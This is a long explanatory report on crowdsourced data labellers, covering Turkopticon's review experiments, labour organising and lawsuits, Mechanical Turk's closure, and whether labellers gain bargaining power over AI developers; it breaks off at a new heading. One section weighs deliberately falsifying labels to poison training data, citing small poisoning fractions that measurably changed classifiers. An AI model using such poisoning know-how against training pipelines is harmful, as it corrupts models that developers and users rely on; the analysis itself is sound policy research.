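Depending on the type of account that posted the task, 61% to 63% of submissions were free of errors, and 3.0% to 5.2% had serious errors, such as finding no alcohol at all. Neither difference was statistically significant.

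The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on quality. Judging by the relative speeds, the well-reviewed accounts received about 740 submissions and the badly reviewed ones about 360, so a difference of five percentage points could easily go undetected. About 45% of submissions came from people who had already done the task, and the same person could work for accounts with different reputations. The task was short and had clear answers, so the result may not apply to work that requires more judgment.

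The researchers suggest that a requester could use a good reputation to get more accurate work instead of faster work. In their data, workers coded each alcoholic item correctly 89.0% of the time. If two workers did every receipt and a third settled disagreements, accuracy would rise to 96.6%. They calculate that cutting the pay per worker to keep the total cost the same would slow the work by 23.7%, and that a well-reviewed requester would still be faster than one without reviews. But they seem to overlook that each item would need about 2.2 answers on average. The well-reviewed requester would therefore finish fewer than half as many items per hour as an unreviewed one who bought single answers at the full price.

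The experiment also disrupted some workers. On the third afternoon, one of them noticed similarities between the accounts and posted a list of them on Reddit. Some workers thought Turkopticon was under attack and stopped working. According to Silberman, the founders had told one of the economists beforehand that the site was not available for experiments. Two moderators complained to the researchers' university, whose ethics board had approved the study, and the researchers apologised. Leaving out the final hours, when workers knew about the experiment, didn't change the main result.

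### Were the reviews accurate?

Workers gain from avoiding badly reviewed requesters only if the reviews are accurate. Benson and colleagues tested their accuracy by having one research assistant choose real tasks according to the requester's reputation and a second do them without seeing the scores.

| Reputation | Tasks | Average advertised pay | Rejected | Days until decision | Average earnings per hour |
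|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 223 | $0.28 | 1.3% | 1.7 | $2.83 |
| None | 164 | $0.16 | 4.3% | 2.3 | $1.96 |
| Bad | 211 | $0.28 | 7.1% | 3.7 | $1.99 |

Well-reviewed and badly reviewed requesters advertised the same average pay per task, so workers could not tell them apart by price. But tasks for well-reviewed requesters paid over 40% more per hour. The researchers estimated that about 80% of this gap arose because badly reviewed requesters' tasks took longer, and 20% because those requesters rejected more work.

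Rejections would also have hurt the worker later. Someone who did only the 211 tasks for badly reviewed requesters would have an approval rate of 92.9%, below the common minimum of 95%, compared with 98.7% for someone who did only the 223 tasks for well-reviewed requesters. The second assistant did all the tasks, so the hourly figures may not be typical, but this assistant didn't know the requesters' reputations, so couldn't have worked harder for the good ones.

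A third study examined what happened during seven outages of Turkopticon's server, which lasted about ten and a half hours on average. Requesters with good scores lost workers if they were little known and gained them if they were well known. Requesters with bad scores were hardly affected, presumably because the workers who used Turkopticon were already avoiding them. The reviews therefore seem to have most helped small, honest requesters whom few workers would otherwise have trusted.

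### Did requesters behave better?

These studies measured workers' choices and the accuracy of the reviews. They did not test whether reviews made requesters pay more or reject less, though Benson and colleagues' theoretical model shows when they might. Suppose a piece of work is worth *y* to the requester, who has promised to pay *w* for it. A fraction *p* of workers see the reviews, and each of the others has a probability *v* of knowing the requester's record from some other source. Workers who know that a requester has cheated stay away. Paying honestly is worthwhile if

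$$\frac{(p+v-pv)(y-w)}{1-\delta}\ge y,$$

where *δ* measures how much the requester values future work and can stand for the chance that they will post again. The left side is the profit from continuing to attract informed workers, and the right side is the gain from keeping one piece of work without paying.

Suppose the work is worth 30 cents, the pay is 20 cents and *v* is 0.1. If 55% of workers see the reviews, honesty is profitable for a requester with at least an 80% chance of posting again. If no workers see them, that chance must be at least 97%. Reviews can therefore give a requester who plans to return regularly a reason to be honest, but not one who needs only a single batch of labels.

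Cheating requesters could also escape the consequences by opening a new account, which was easy at the time of the experiment. Amazon later made this harder by requiring a unique tax number. Requesters could also rely on workers who didn't use Turkopticon. In November 2013, more than a fifth of the requesters on the site had a bad reputation by Benson and colleagues' definition, meaning that all their scores were below 3 and their pay score was below 2.

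There is good evidence that Turkopticon helped workers avoid bad requesters, but much less that it changed how requesters behaved. Requesters told Turkopticon's founders that the prospect of a bad review influenced how they designed tasks and judged work. The graduate student whom workers harassed promised to raise the pay, but the student had also received many threats, so the promise is poor evidence for the effect of reviews alone. Ten years after the founders' first survey, Turkopticon, by then a worker-led organisation, found that mass rejections were still workers' main concern.

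### Could reviews change a dataset?

Reviews could affect who labels a dataset by steering workers towards some requesters and away from others. No study described here trained models on labels collected by requesters with different reputations, so any effect on models is an inference.

Experienced workers seem the most likely to avoid a badly reviewed requester. Turkopticon's founders believed that most professional workers used it. Academic requesters who spent more than 60 hours reading workers' forums reported in *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014) that experienced workers resented newcomers who accepted low pay, much as union members resent strike-breakers. One requester told Silberman and Irani that a bad reputation had made it effectively impossible to attract workers who would do good work.

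The receipt experiment doesn't support that requester's claim. Most people who worked for the badly reviewed accounts probably didn't use Turkopticon, yet they were about as accurate as the mix of users and non-users who worked for the well-reviewed ones. Losing Turkopticon's users may therefore do little harm to a simple factual dataset, but it might matter more for tasks that take practice, such as applying a long set of medical guidelines.

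Accuracy is also the wrong measure for preference labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of Turkopticon users prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, compared with 40% of other workers. If users made up 55% of a well-reviewed requester's workers, 51% of those workers would prefer the blunt answer. If a badly reviewed requester attracted only non-users, 40% would. The two requesters' reward models would favour opposite answers, even though both had posted the same task at the same price. Neither requester would be likely to notice, since requesters could not see who had avoided their tasks.

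A good reputation could also damage a dataset. Benson and colleagues suggest that a requester known for paying regardless of quality might attract workers who make little effort, though they found no sign of this in their experiment. Requesters who gave in to threats of bad reviews could pay for worthless labels and leave them out of their own training data, but each approval raised the worker's approval rate and made it easier for that worker to label data for other requesters.

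## What has collective organising by labellers achieved?

Labellers have organised over rejected work, low pay, dismissals and psychological harm from disturbing material. What they achieved depended heavily on whether they were freelancers on a platform, who could only try to persuade its owner, or employees, who could also go to a labour court.

### Dynamo

Mechanical Turk workers' forums were poor places to plan a campaign. Many had started as breakaways after quarrels on older forums, and workers disagreed strongly about what they could reasonably expect from requesters. Irani (2025), in *Turkopticon: From Software to Worker Organizing*, recalls that some workers were afraid to mention organising at all, because arguments could escalate into what they called "mega-drama".

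Dynamo was a website, separate from Mechanical Turk, where the platform's workers could organise. Niloufar Salehi, Lilly Irani, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, including the workers Kristy Milland and Clickhappier, described it in *We Are Dynamo* (2015). Members proved that they worked on Mechanical Turk by doing a task there, but took part under pseudonyms. Any member could propose an idea, the others voted on it, and ideas with enough support became campaigns.

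Two campaigns progressed to public action. In one, workers wrote guidelines for academic requesters on matters such as fair pay, honest time estimates and when to reject work. Researchers could sign the guidelines, but nobody could enforce them. In the other, workers wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in late 2014, saying that they were human beings, not algorithms, and that Amazon should stop selling them as cheap labour. The letters attracted press coverage, but Amazon did not change how the platform treated workers. Irani writes that in Turkopticon's first decade, which included this campaign, Amazon did nothing about the causes of the harm workers had reported.

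Salehi and colleagues describe two ways campaigns failed. Some stalled because people agreed with an idea and then waited for someone else to act. Others broke down in hostility when members argued over the details. To make progress, campaigns needed someone to set deadlines for debates, draft documents and keep up morale, which was unpaid work for people who earned by the task. Dynamo also depended on Amazon's platform to verify its members, and lost that means of verification in 2015.

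### Turkopticon becomes a workers' organisation

Irani hoped that workers who shared reviews on Turkopticon would go on to organise. By 2019, ten years after its launch, they had not, and its volunteers were burning out.

Irani obtained a grant and invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops, which forty workers attended. The group decided to spend the money on training workers and their allies to organise, instead of hiring an organiser as originally planned, because workers knew their own communities best. A core committee with members from the United States, the United Kingdom and Venezuela took over, and only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on key decisions. The committee promised not to pursue gains for one group of workers at another's expense, which mattered because requesters on the platform could exclude whole countries.

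The job of running the software was harder to hand over. Irani recruited two workers to learn web programming, but the site depended on several layers of technology that take years to master. Two students then tried to rebuild it with off-the-shelf tools, but these were unsuitable or too expensive. Eventually, volunteer engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology employees, maintained the site under the workers' direction.

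The committee also asked better-paid technology workers for regular donations, because its members earned nothing while organising and did not want to depend on foundations.

### The campaign against mass rejections

The committee chose its first campaign by surveying workers in 2020. It avoided subjects that divided them, such as what a minimum wage should be. An overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that mass rejections were unfair.

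Sherry Stanley, a worker in West Virginia who became Turkopticon's first lead organiser, did about 80 simple tasks for a requester and later found more than 80 rejections on the account. Neither the requester nor Amazon answered Stanley's emails. Other workers were reluctant to complain about requesters. One told the committee that after a worker posted bad reviews and contacted a requester's ethics board, the requester found out the worker's real name and threatened to report the worker to the authorities for harassment.

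After consulting workers' forums and sympathetic requesters, the committee made two demands in a 2021 petition:

- When a requester rejects all the work, Amazon should limit how many of those rejections count towards a worker's approval rate, for example to ten a day.
- Amazon should consult a coalition of workers' forums about solutions.

The limit would have made a large difference to workers with short records. Eighty rejections in one day cut the approval rate of a worker with 1,000 approved tasks to 92.6%. If only ten of them counted, the rate would be 99.0%, and the worker would still qualify for nearly all tasks. The limit might also have made workers less afraid to give an honest answer that differed from the majority's.

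This was a modest demand, since requesters could still have refused payment for every task, and the petition accepted that some workers deserved rejection. A careless worker would have had no protection if the requester had accepted other people's work. The wording would also have let a requester escape the limit by approving a handful of tasks and rejecting the rest.

A few thousand people signed. Over three years, Amazon corresponded with the committee and met its members, but made no commitment. The organiser Krista Pawlowski described the last meeting on a Mozilla podcast in 2023. The committee had brought a worker whose approval rate had fallen so far after a mass rejection that she could no longer work on the platform. According to Pawlowski, Amazon's staff admitted the rejections were unfair but said they could not remove them from workers' records. Amazon ran the system that stored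 those records and already let requesters reverse a rejection within 30 days, so the obstacle was probably its policy rather than the technology.

### Seventy thousand rejected tasks

In 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of the tasks it had posted at a penny each. Irani reports that Amazon admitted six months later that the rejections were wrong. The requester had made a coding error in the task, and disappeared after rejecting the work. One Amazon representative asked the organisers whether they knew what name AI Insights was now using.

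Amazon refused to compensate the workers for lost pay or damaged approval rates, although its terms prohibited rejecting work without good cause.

The unpaid tasks were worth a penny each and $700 in total, so the damage to workers' approval rates was the larger loss. Suppose a worker with 10,000 approved tasks and no rejections then did 700 of the unpaid tasks. The worker would have lost $7, but their approval rate would have dropped from 100% to 93.5%, and they would have needed another 59,300 approved tasks to return to 99%. Repaying everyone would have cost Amazon less than the meetings did, which suggests that it was unwilling to take responsibility for requesters' decisions.

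### Help for individual workers

Turkopticon had more success with individual problems. Krystal Kauffman, who succeeded Stanley as lead organiser, wrote in 2024 that the group had set up a system to get mistakenly suspended accounts reinstated. It also sent Amazon a weekly report on requesters who approved little of the work they received, and asked Amazon's staff to clarify new requirements such as a European tax form. Requesters also asked the group for help with their own accounts.

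Workers who depended on Mechanical Turk could regain their income when their accounts were restored. Turkopticon did not say how many accounts it recovered, and Amazon did not have to act on the weekly reports. These gains also depended on a good relationship with Amazon's staff and were not made into rules that workers could rely on.

In May 2024 the group extended its work to all data workers, because much of the labelling had moved to other platforms. Its organisers spoke at AI research conferences and sent comments to the White House. Irani, who took part in the campaigns and has an interest in their success, says they did not win their demands. Mechanical Turk closed in September 2026 without adopting the limit on rejections.

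### Google's raters in the United States

Most of the raters who judge Google's search results and AI answers work for outside vendors. Several thousand worked for a subsidiary of Appen and campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union for a $15 minimum hourly wage, which Google had promised to many of its contractors' staff but not to these raters. In January 2023 their pay rose from about $10 an hour to between $14 and $14.50.

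An extra $4 an hour comes to $100 a week for someone working 25 hours. The union credited its campaign for the raise, although wages for low-paid work were rising across the United States at the time. The raters could point to a standard that Google had already set for other workers, which made their demand easier to explain and harder to dismiss as unaffordable. When raters at another vendor, GlobalLogic, complained in 2025, Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed them and were responsible for their working conditions.

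The later survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggests the raise did not solve the wider problem. In 2025, 86% of the US data workers who responded worried about meeting their financial obligations, and 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. The two organisations called on AI companies and their contractors to let workers organise and bargain without fear of breaching non-disclosure agreements.

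### The moderators' lawsuits in Kenya

The largest legal fight began with content moderators, who decide which posts a social network should remove. Their work is closely related to labelling, and the same outsourcing firms often sell both. One of these firms, Sama, ran Facebook's moderation centre in Nairobi from 2019 and also employed Kenyans to label toxic text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour.

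Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, lost his job at Sama in 2019 after organising a strike and trying to form a union. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging human trafficking, union-busting, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support. Sama had called earlier press allegations about its treatment of moderators "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

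The dispute grew in early 2023, when the moderation centre closed and more than 200 people lost their jobs. Nothias, a New York University researcher who summarised the lawsuits in 2026, writes that 183 moderators sued in March. They claimed unfair dismissal and said that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Later reports give up to 187 plaintiffs. Sama replied that leaving content moderation had been its own decision, that it had consulted staff and that it had "followed Kenyan law in every aspect".

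Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The judges rejected this repeatedly:

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | A labour court judge refuses to remove Meta from Motaung's case |
| June 2023 | Another judge finds that Meta is the moderators' "true employer", and orders continued pay and psychological care |
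| October 2023 | Settlement talks collapse |
| December 2023 | The court declines to hold Meta in contempt |
| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to stop the cases |
| February 2026 | The labour court postpones its expected rulings |
| April 2026 | The court orders officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify |

The finding about the "true employer" had the widest implications, because outsourcing usually protects a client from claims by a contractor's staff. Nothias explains that Judge Byram Ongaya based it partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the plaintiffs, described the decision in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) as probably the first of its kind in the world. The finding was part of an interim order, not a final judgment.

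The same order helped the moderators much less financially. They said they had not received the pay, and asked the court to punish Meta for contempt. Justice Nduma Nderi refused, saying the companies had done "various things which they thought were lawful" (DW, *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*).

The two sides also disagreed about why the talks failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of asking for more time and then refusing to accept responsibility. DW reports that the moderators had turned down an offer they considered too low.

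Moderators had earned about $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Paying 187 people at that rate would cost about $77,000 a month, a trivial sum for Meta. Being held responsible for contractors' workers in other countries could cost it far more, which may explain why it fought hard over jurisdiction.

Rulings in both cases were due on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them, which frustrated the plaintiffs (allAfrica, *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners*, 2026). The order to testify followed on 22 April (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). No final award has been reported in either case.

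The dismissals also led to a union. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, with support from Kenya's Communications Workers' Union, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's account of the dismissal case. The new union's members came from several outsourcing firms, so it did not depend on any one contractor staying in business.

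### Why did Sama close?

In November 2026 Sama told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter seen by TIME (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama cited lawsuits as the reason, but it had also lost a major customer that year.

After leaving moderation, Sama continued to label AI data for Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended a "major engagement" with Sama, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama tried unsuccessfully to keep the work and announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Meta's decision followed reports that Sama's workers had been reviewing intimate videos recorded by people wearing Meta's smart glasses.

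Legal costs and the loss of Meta's business could each have damaged Sama, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more. Sama's closure therefore cannot be attributed simply to the moderators' lawsuits. But if the lawsuits contributed to it, some of the harm fell on labellers who had not sued.

The liquidation also makes Meta's liability more important to the moderators, because damages won from Sama may be worth little if other creditors have claims on the same assets. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, has since called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor while another company benefits (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

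### Unions and works councils in Europe

Telus moderated content for Meta in Barcelona until 2025, when it dismissed 2,062 people, citing the end of Meta's contract. The main unions agreed a redundancy package. A smaller union, FIST, sued both companies to get the dismissals cancelled, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

More than half of the dismissed workers had already started legal action over pay, alleging that Telus discriminated by language and origin. FIST says Telus dismissed the workers in retaliation for exercising their rights. The timing is consistent with both that allegation and Telus's explanation, since a contractor that loses its main client has less work to offer. FIST is trying to get the jobs back, whereas the larger unions secured terms for workers who were leaving.

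In Germany, workers have set up works councils at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus. Employees elect these councils, and German law gives them rights to information and consultation and a say in matters such as working hours, although bargaining over wages belongs mainly to unions. A council can therefore raise concerns about working conditions with management before a dispute reaches court. It can't prevent a client from moving its contract to another firm, and it doesn't represent genuinely self-employed people who label from home.

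### Associations across employers

Other groups admit workers regardless of employer. Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants better pay and benefits, better mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general is the former labeller Michael Geoffrey Asia. According to Koebler, the association held one of its largest events in February 2026 in a Nairobi park, where it signed up members and helped them tell their stories. The association has not yet reported a change in any company's pay or contracts.

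The Data Workers' Inquiry, which the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) helped found, also mainly produces testimony. Workers investigate their own conditions and publish the results as essays, podcasts or comics, along with political demands. Contributors include Venezuelan and Kenyan workers and a Syrian refugee in Lebanon. In a recent report, Susana Opazo, a worker in Chile, describes filming her own housework so that companies can train robots on the recordings. Such accounts reveal work that companies' secrecy agreements help to hide, but no one is obliged to respond to them.

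DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr launched Data Workers United with workers from several countries in late November 2026. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that more than a hundred people attended the online opening. One attendee asked how to organise where no community of workers exists yet. An experienced worker from Venezuela advised talking to others and collecting information, and a Kenyan suggested looking for people going through the same thing.

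The founders of Data Workers United plan to spend two years building a network that offers training and supports labour disputes, and hope to hold a world congress in autumn 2027. A philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam, provides the money. The funding pays for time that low-paid workers could not afford to give unpaid, but it creates the kind of dependence on a funder that Turkopticon's committee had tried to reduce. Data Workers United is too new to have won anything from an employer.

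### Pay, procedure and attention

Google's raters made the clearest gain in pay. They had an identifiable wage to raise, and Google had a public minimum pay rate that it could extend to them. The Barcelona unions obtained a settlement, but only for people losing their jobs. In Nairobi, a judge ordered that moderators continue to be paid, but they say they never received the money.

Procedural gains were more common. Turkopticon got accounts reinstated, probably because correcting a mistaken suspension cost Amazon almost nothing and did not require it to overrule a paying requester. The Kenyan moderators established the right to take Meta to trial in Kenya, which is much more valuable, but this took more than two years of hearings and the support of lawyers and campaigners. Works councils give German employees a formal channel to management without a lawsuit.

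Letters, testimony and conference speeches have mostly won attention, which can help a group recruit members or raise money. The publicity may also have put pressure on Google and Meta. But public sympathy alone did not change Mechanical Turk's rules. Amazon was free to listen to Turkopticon for three years and decline both of its demands, whereas Meta had to answer the Kenyan moderators in court.

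## Does control over labels give workers bargaining power?

Amazon could turn down Turkopticon's demands because refusing did it very little harm. But developers need labellers' work to train many of their models, so in theory a group that withheld its labels, or deliberately got them wrong, could harm a company that ignored its demands.

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) make a general version of this argument. They define data leverage as the power people gain from generating data that computing technologies depend on, and describe three ways to use it. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply data meant to make the technology work worse. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor.

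Vincent and colleagues were writing about ordinary users, whose clicks, ratings and posts train search engines and recommendation systems for free. Labellers have fewer options. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's participation agreement, labels were "work made for hire" and belonged to the requester, so workers could refuse to make new labels but could not delete existing ones or offer them to another company.

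Labellers also lose more by striking, because they give up income, while users who stop rating films only get worse recommendations. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, the medians in the 2025 survey of US data workers, loses $435 by striking for a week. If the strike wins a raise of $1 an hour, it takes 15 weeks to make up the loss, and the project may not last that long.

### What would a strike cost the developer?

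Models usually gain less from each additional label than from the one before, so losing a few labels does little damage. Suppose a classifier's error rate is proportional to *n*^(−0.3), where *n* is the number of labels it learns from. Losing a fifth of the labels would then raise the error rate by about 7%, while losing nine-tenths would double it.

For the same reason, Vincent and colleagues argue that a small group may achieve more by helping a small competitor. If the people who made 10,000 of a company's 100,000 labels had worked instead for a rival with only 1,000, the company's error rate would be about 3% higher and the rival's would be half as high.

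A strike does more damage if it cuts off labels the company can't easily do without. Vincent and colleagues suggest recruiting the most valuable contributors or withholding one kind of data. Five people wrote 70% of the CommonsenseQA dataset, so a strike by those five would have stopped most of the work for a while.

These calculations assume that nobody replaces the strikers. In practice, the cost of replacing them limits what they can win. Suppose 200 labellers are each due to work 1,000 hours, and the company could recruit and train replacements at the same wage for $2,000 each. That comes to $400,000 over 200,000 hours, so replacing everyone is cheaper than granting a raise of more than $2 an hour. If replacing them also delayed a product at a cost of $10 million, the limit would rise to $52 an hour. Labellers' bargaining power may therefore depend more on how urgently the developer needs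 the labels than on how many they make.

Falsified labels can do more damage per person than missing ones. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers noticeably changed a classifier by poisoning 3% or less of its training data. But if the company detects the false data and deletes it, the poisoning has the same effect as a strike. Labellers who are caught may also lose their pay and accounts.

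Falsifying labels is also an awkward way to bargain, because a threat works only if the company knows about it. Once it knows, it can search for the false labels or discard everything the group has submitted. If the group keeps its plan secret, the false labels may damage the model, but the company won't know what to concede to stop it.

### What happened when workers withheld their labour?

Through Turkopticon's reviews, workers came close to a permanent boycott of bad requesters. They could take part without losing much income, since they could do another requester's tasks instead. This slowed the completion of badly reviewed requesters' tasks, but nobody has shown that it made those requesters reject less of the work they received.

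Workers held a conventional strike in Dublin in 2026 at Covalen, an outsourcing firm that supplies Meta with content moderation and AI annotation. Covalen had begun cutting jobs in late 2025, and about 300 people lost theirs. Many of them did annotation work, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). The company offered only the legal minimum redundancy pay, which in Ireland is two weeks' pay per year of service plus one more week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Someone with three years' service would get at most €4,200.

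Members of the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) at Covalen struck in January for better terms. They also wanted the company to recognise the union and bargain with it, according to CWU's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026). In April Covalen announced about 720 more potential redundancies at a site that employed about 2,000 people. The union struck again in May, still seeking recognition as well as better redundancy pay, according to RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*.

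The strikers had little choice about the timing, but Meta already wanted less of their work, which weakened the strike. In March Meta had announced plans to use advanced AI and rely less on outside suppliers for moderation, and Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks job losses, links the April redundancies to that strategy. The published accounts of the dispute don't report any effect on Meta's models or its supply of training data.

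Content moderators have gone on strike elsewhere too. Daniel Motaung organised a strike at Sama, and the founders of Data Workers United cite the first moderators' strikes in Spain as an inspiration, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*. These workers stopped removing posts, so their strikes are only indirect evidence of whether withholding labels gives workers bargaining power.

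No labellers in any of these disputes are known to have falsified labels to win a demand. Vincent and colleagues mention a similar case among paid workers, in which Uber and Lyft drivers gave the apps false information about whether they were available.

Workers also can't withhold training data if they don't know they are supplying it. At a garment factory near Delhi, managers told tailors that the small cameras on their heads would let clients see the quality of their work, but the tailors suspected the real purpose was to train AI. Yadav (2026) reports in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* that some of them opened the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and voices. Labellers know they are producing data, but many don't know who it is for.

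### Can developers replace labellers?

A developer can replace striking labellers with other people or with a model. Ordinary labelling tasks need little training, and vendors recruit in many countries, so a strike in one country may move the work to another. On Mechanical Turk, few workers knew each other, so most potential replacements would have had no personal tie to the strikers.

AI-generated labels weaken labellers' bargaining position even if they are slightly worse than human ones, because they are cheap and immediately available. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless using preference labels from another model, which judged answers against written principles. Anthropic still used human labels for helpfulness. Some public preference datasets also use AI judges. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers with software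 instead of collecting a preference label for each one.

Labellers who pass tasks to a chatbot make themselves easier to replace, because the requester could do the same and save the fee. This applies less to tasks that chatbots do badly and that workers therefore do themselves.

Yet frontier developers still buy a great deal of human work. Mercor alone took in about $559 million from makers of large general-purpose models in the first half of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, the market for labelled data has grown, but buyers now pay for curated workforces and expert annotation instead of tasks at a few cents each.

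This spending does not mean that the typical labeller has become harder to replace. Mercor's revenue also comes from services other than labelling, and one hour of work by a lawyer paid $400 an hour costs as much as nearly 27 hours by a labeller paid $15 an hour. A developer could spend more on people while employing fewer of them.

The shift gives some specialists more leverage. If a lawyer who writes the scoring rules for legal tasks stops work, a vendor may need weeks to find someone equally qualified. But specialists can often earn well elsewhere, so they may respond to poor conditions by leaving instead of organising. Their bargaining power doesn't help Kenyan labellers earning a few dollars a day unless the two groups make demands together.

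### How Mechanical Turk closed

A platform's owner can also decide to leave the business. Amazon began winding down Mechanical Turk on 30 June 2026, when it posted a notice that the site would stop accepting new customers on 30 July, according to TechNews' *營運 21 年走入歷史！亞馬遜群眾外包平台 MTurk 停收新客戶，零工平台鼻祖淡出舞台* (2026). In the notice, at the top of the participation agreement, Amazon wrote that "existing users will not be impacted by this change". Сизов (2026) reports in *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk* that Amazon promised to keep improving the site's security and availability but planned no new features. Some workers on Reddit took this to mean that the platform was finished.

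On 25 August, eight weeks after the first notice, Amazon announced that the whole Mechanical Turk site would close on 30 September. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the yellow banner announcing the closure, and that the news spread through workers' groups and forums. On 27 August, Amazon sent a bulk email thanking workers for their contributions and asking them to update their payment details.

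Workers therefore had about five weeks to replace the income, and the approval rates they had spent years protecting would no longer give them access to tasks. Requesters could approve work and pay bonuses until 30 October, and transaction records were to stay available until 28 January 2027, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026).

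Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment" of its programs, but others have suggested reasons. One of Turkopticon's organisers told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years, as Amazon invested less in it and many workers moved to competitors. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* points out that AI developers now tend to use specialised vendors with vetted experts, and that workers' use of language models had made the site less valuable as a source of human data. A Reddit user quoted by Сизов blamed bots and fraud for driving away workers and researchers.

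These explanations are compatible, and none of them involves pressure from organised workers. Workers who left for competitors in effect moved their labour to a rival, as in conscious data contribution. But they left individually and without a shared demand, and Amazon closed the platform instead of improving its terms to win them back.

The closure also shows whom a strike would have hurt. If workers had withheld $1,000 worth of labour, Amazon would have lost $200 to $450 in fees, while requesters would have lost the labels. The Next Web reports that some insurance and travel companies depended on the site and had to look for alternatives in a hurry. But only Amazon could change its rules on rejections, and it was willing to give up the whole business.

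### Contractors, prices and secrecy

Mechanical Turk's participation agreement classed workers as independent contractors, with no right to sick leave, holiday pay or compensation for injuries. US labour law protects most private-sector employees who strike, but not independent contractors. Even employees generally lose that protection if they stay on the job and deliberately work slowly or badly, so withholding labels is legally safer than falsifying them.

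Contractors who agree on a price also risk being accused of price fixing. Irani explains that dockworkers once ran hiring halls, through which they shared out jobs and set rates together, but that US antitrust law treats independent contractors as separate companies.

This has happened to people who were selling little more than their own time. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients for a fee set by the city refused to take new cases until the city raised it. It did, but in 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*. The law is not entirely settled. In 2022 a federal appeals court decided that jockeys in Puerto Rico could strike over pay even if they were independent contractors, but that ruling binds courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states.

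Labellers could avoid the problem by proving that they are employees. Irani notes that this would have been harder for Mechanical Turk workers than for Uber drivers, because they worked for many requesters. The Mechanical Turk workers might have argued that Amazon and the requester were joint employers. Such cases can take years or even decades, so they do little to help workers who need money soon.

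Secrecy agreements are a more basic obstacle to organising. To plan an effective strike, labellers need to know which company wants their labels, how soon it needs them and who else is making them. Vendors often forbid workers to discuss these things, so workers who together have enough leverage may never find each other. An experienced labeller who breaks the agreement to recruit others risks being sued or losing work before the strike begins.

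### New rules on platform work

Kauffman writes that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law protecting data workers. The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024, giving member states until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws on employment status and on platforms' use of algorithms to manage people. The directive covers online tasks as well as deliveries and driving, and according to The Next Web it applies to platforms like Mechanical Turk.

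The directive requires each country to presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform can then try to prove otherwise. A labeller may benefit from this presumption if the platform sets the pay, monitors the work and restricts access to tasks, but may not if they choose freely among many requesters.

Some of the directive's protections also apply to the self-employed. If an automated system suspends an account or refuses payment, the platform must give written reasons, and the worker can ask for a human to review the decision. This might not help workers on a site like Mechanical Turk when a human requester rejects their work. Platforms must also let workers contact each other privately, which Mechanical Turk never did. Under European Commission guidelines from 2022, self-employed people who work alone can negotiate jointly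 with a platform over their conditions without breaching EU competition law.

These rules protect people who work in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so a labeller in Nairobi could not use them against a German platform. They also don't require a platform to stay in business, and Mechanical Turk closed two months before the deadline.

Rules from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, could reach more countries. In June 2025 delegates to its annual conference agreed to prepare a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation on platform work, and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. The draft covers online work. But ILO conventions bind only countries that ratify them, and normally take effect a year after the first two ratifications. A convention adopted in June 2026 could not be in force by that December, so labellers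 cannot yet rely on it in a dispute.

### Who is harmed when labellers alter labels?

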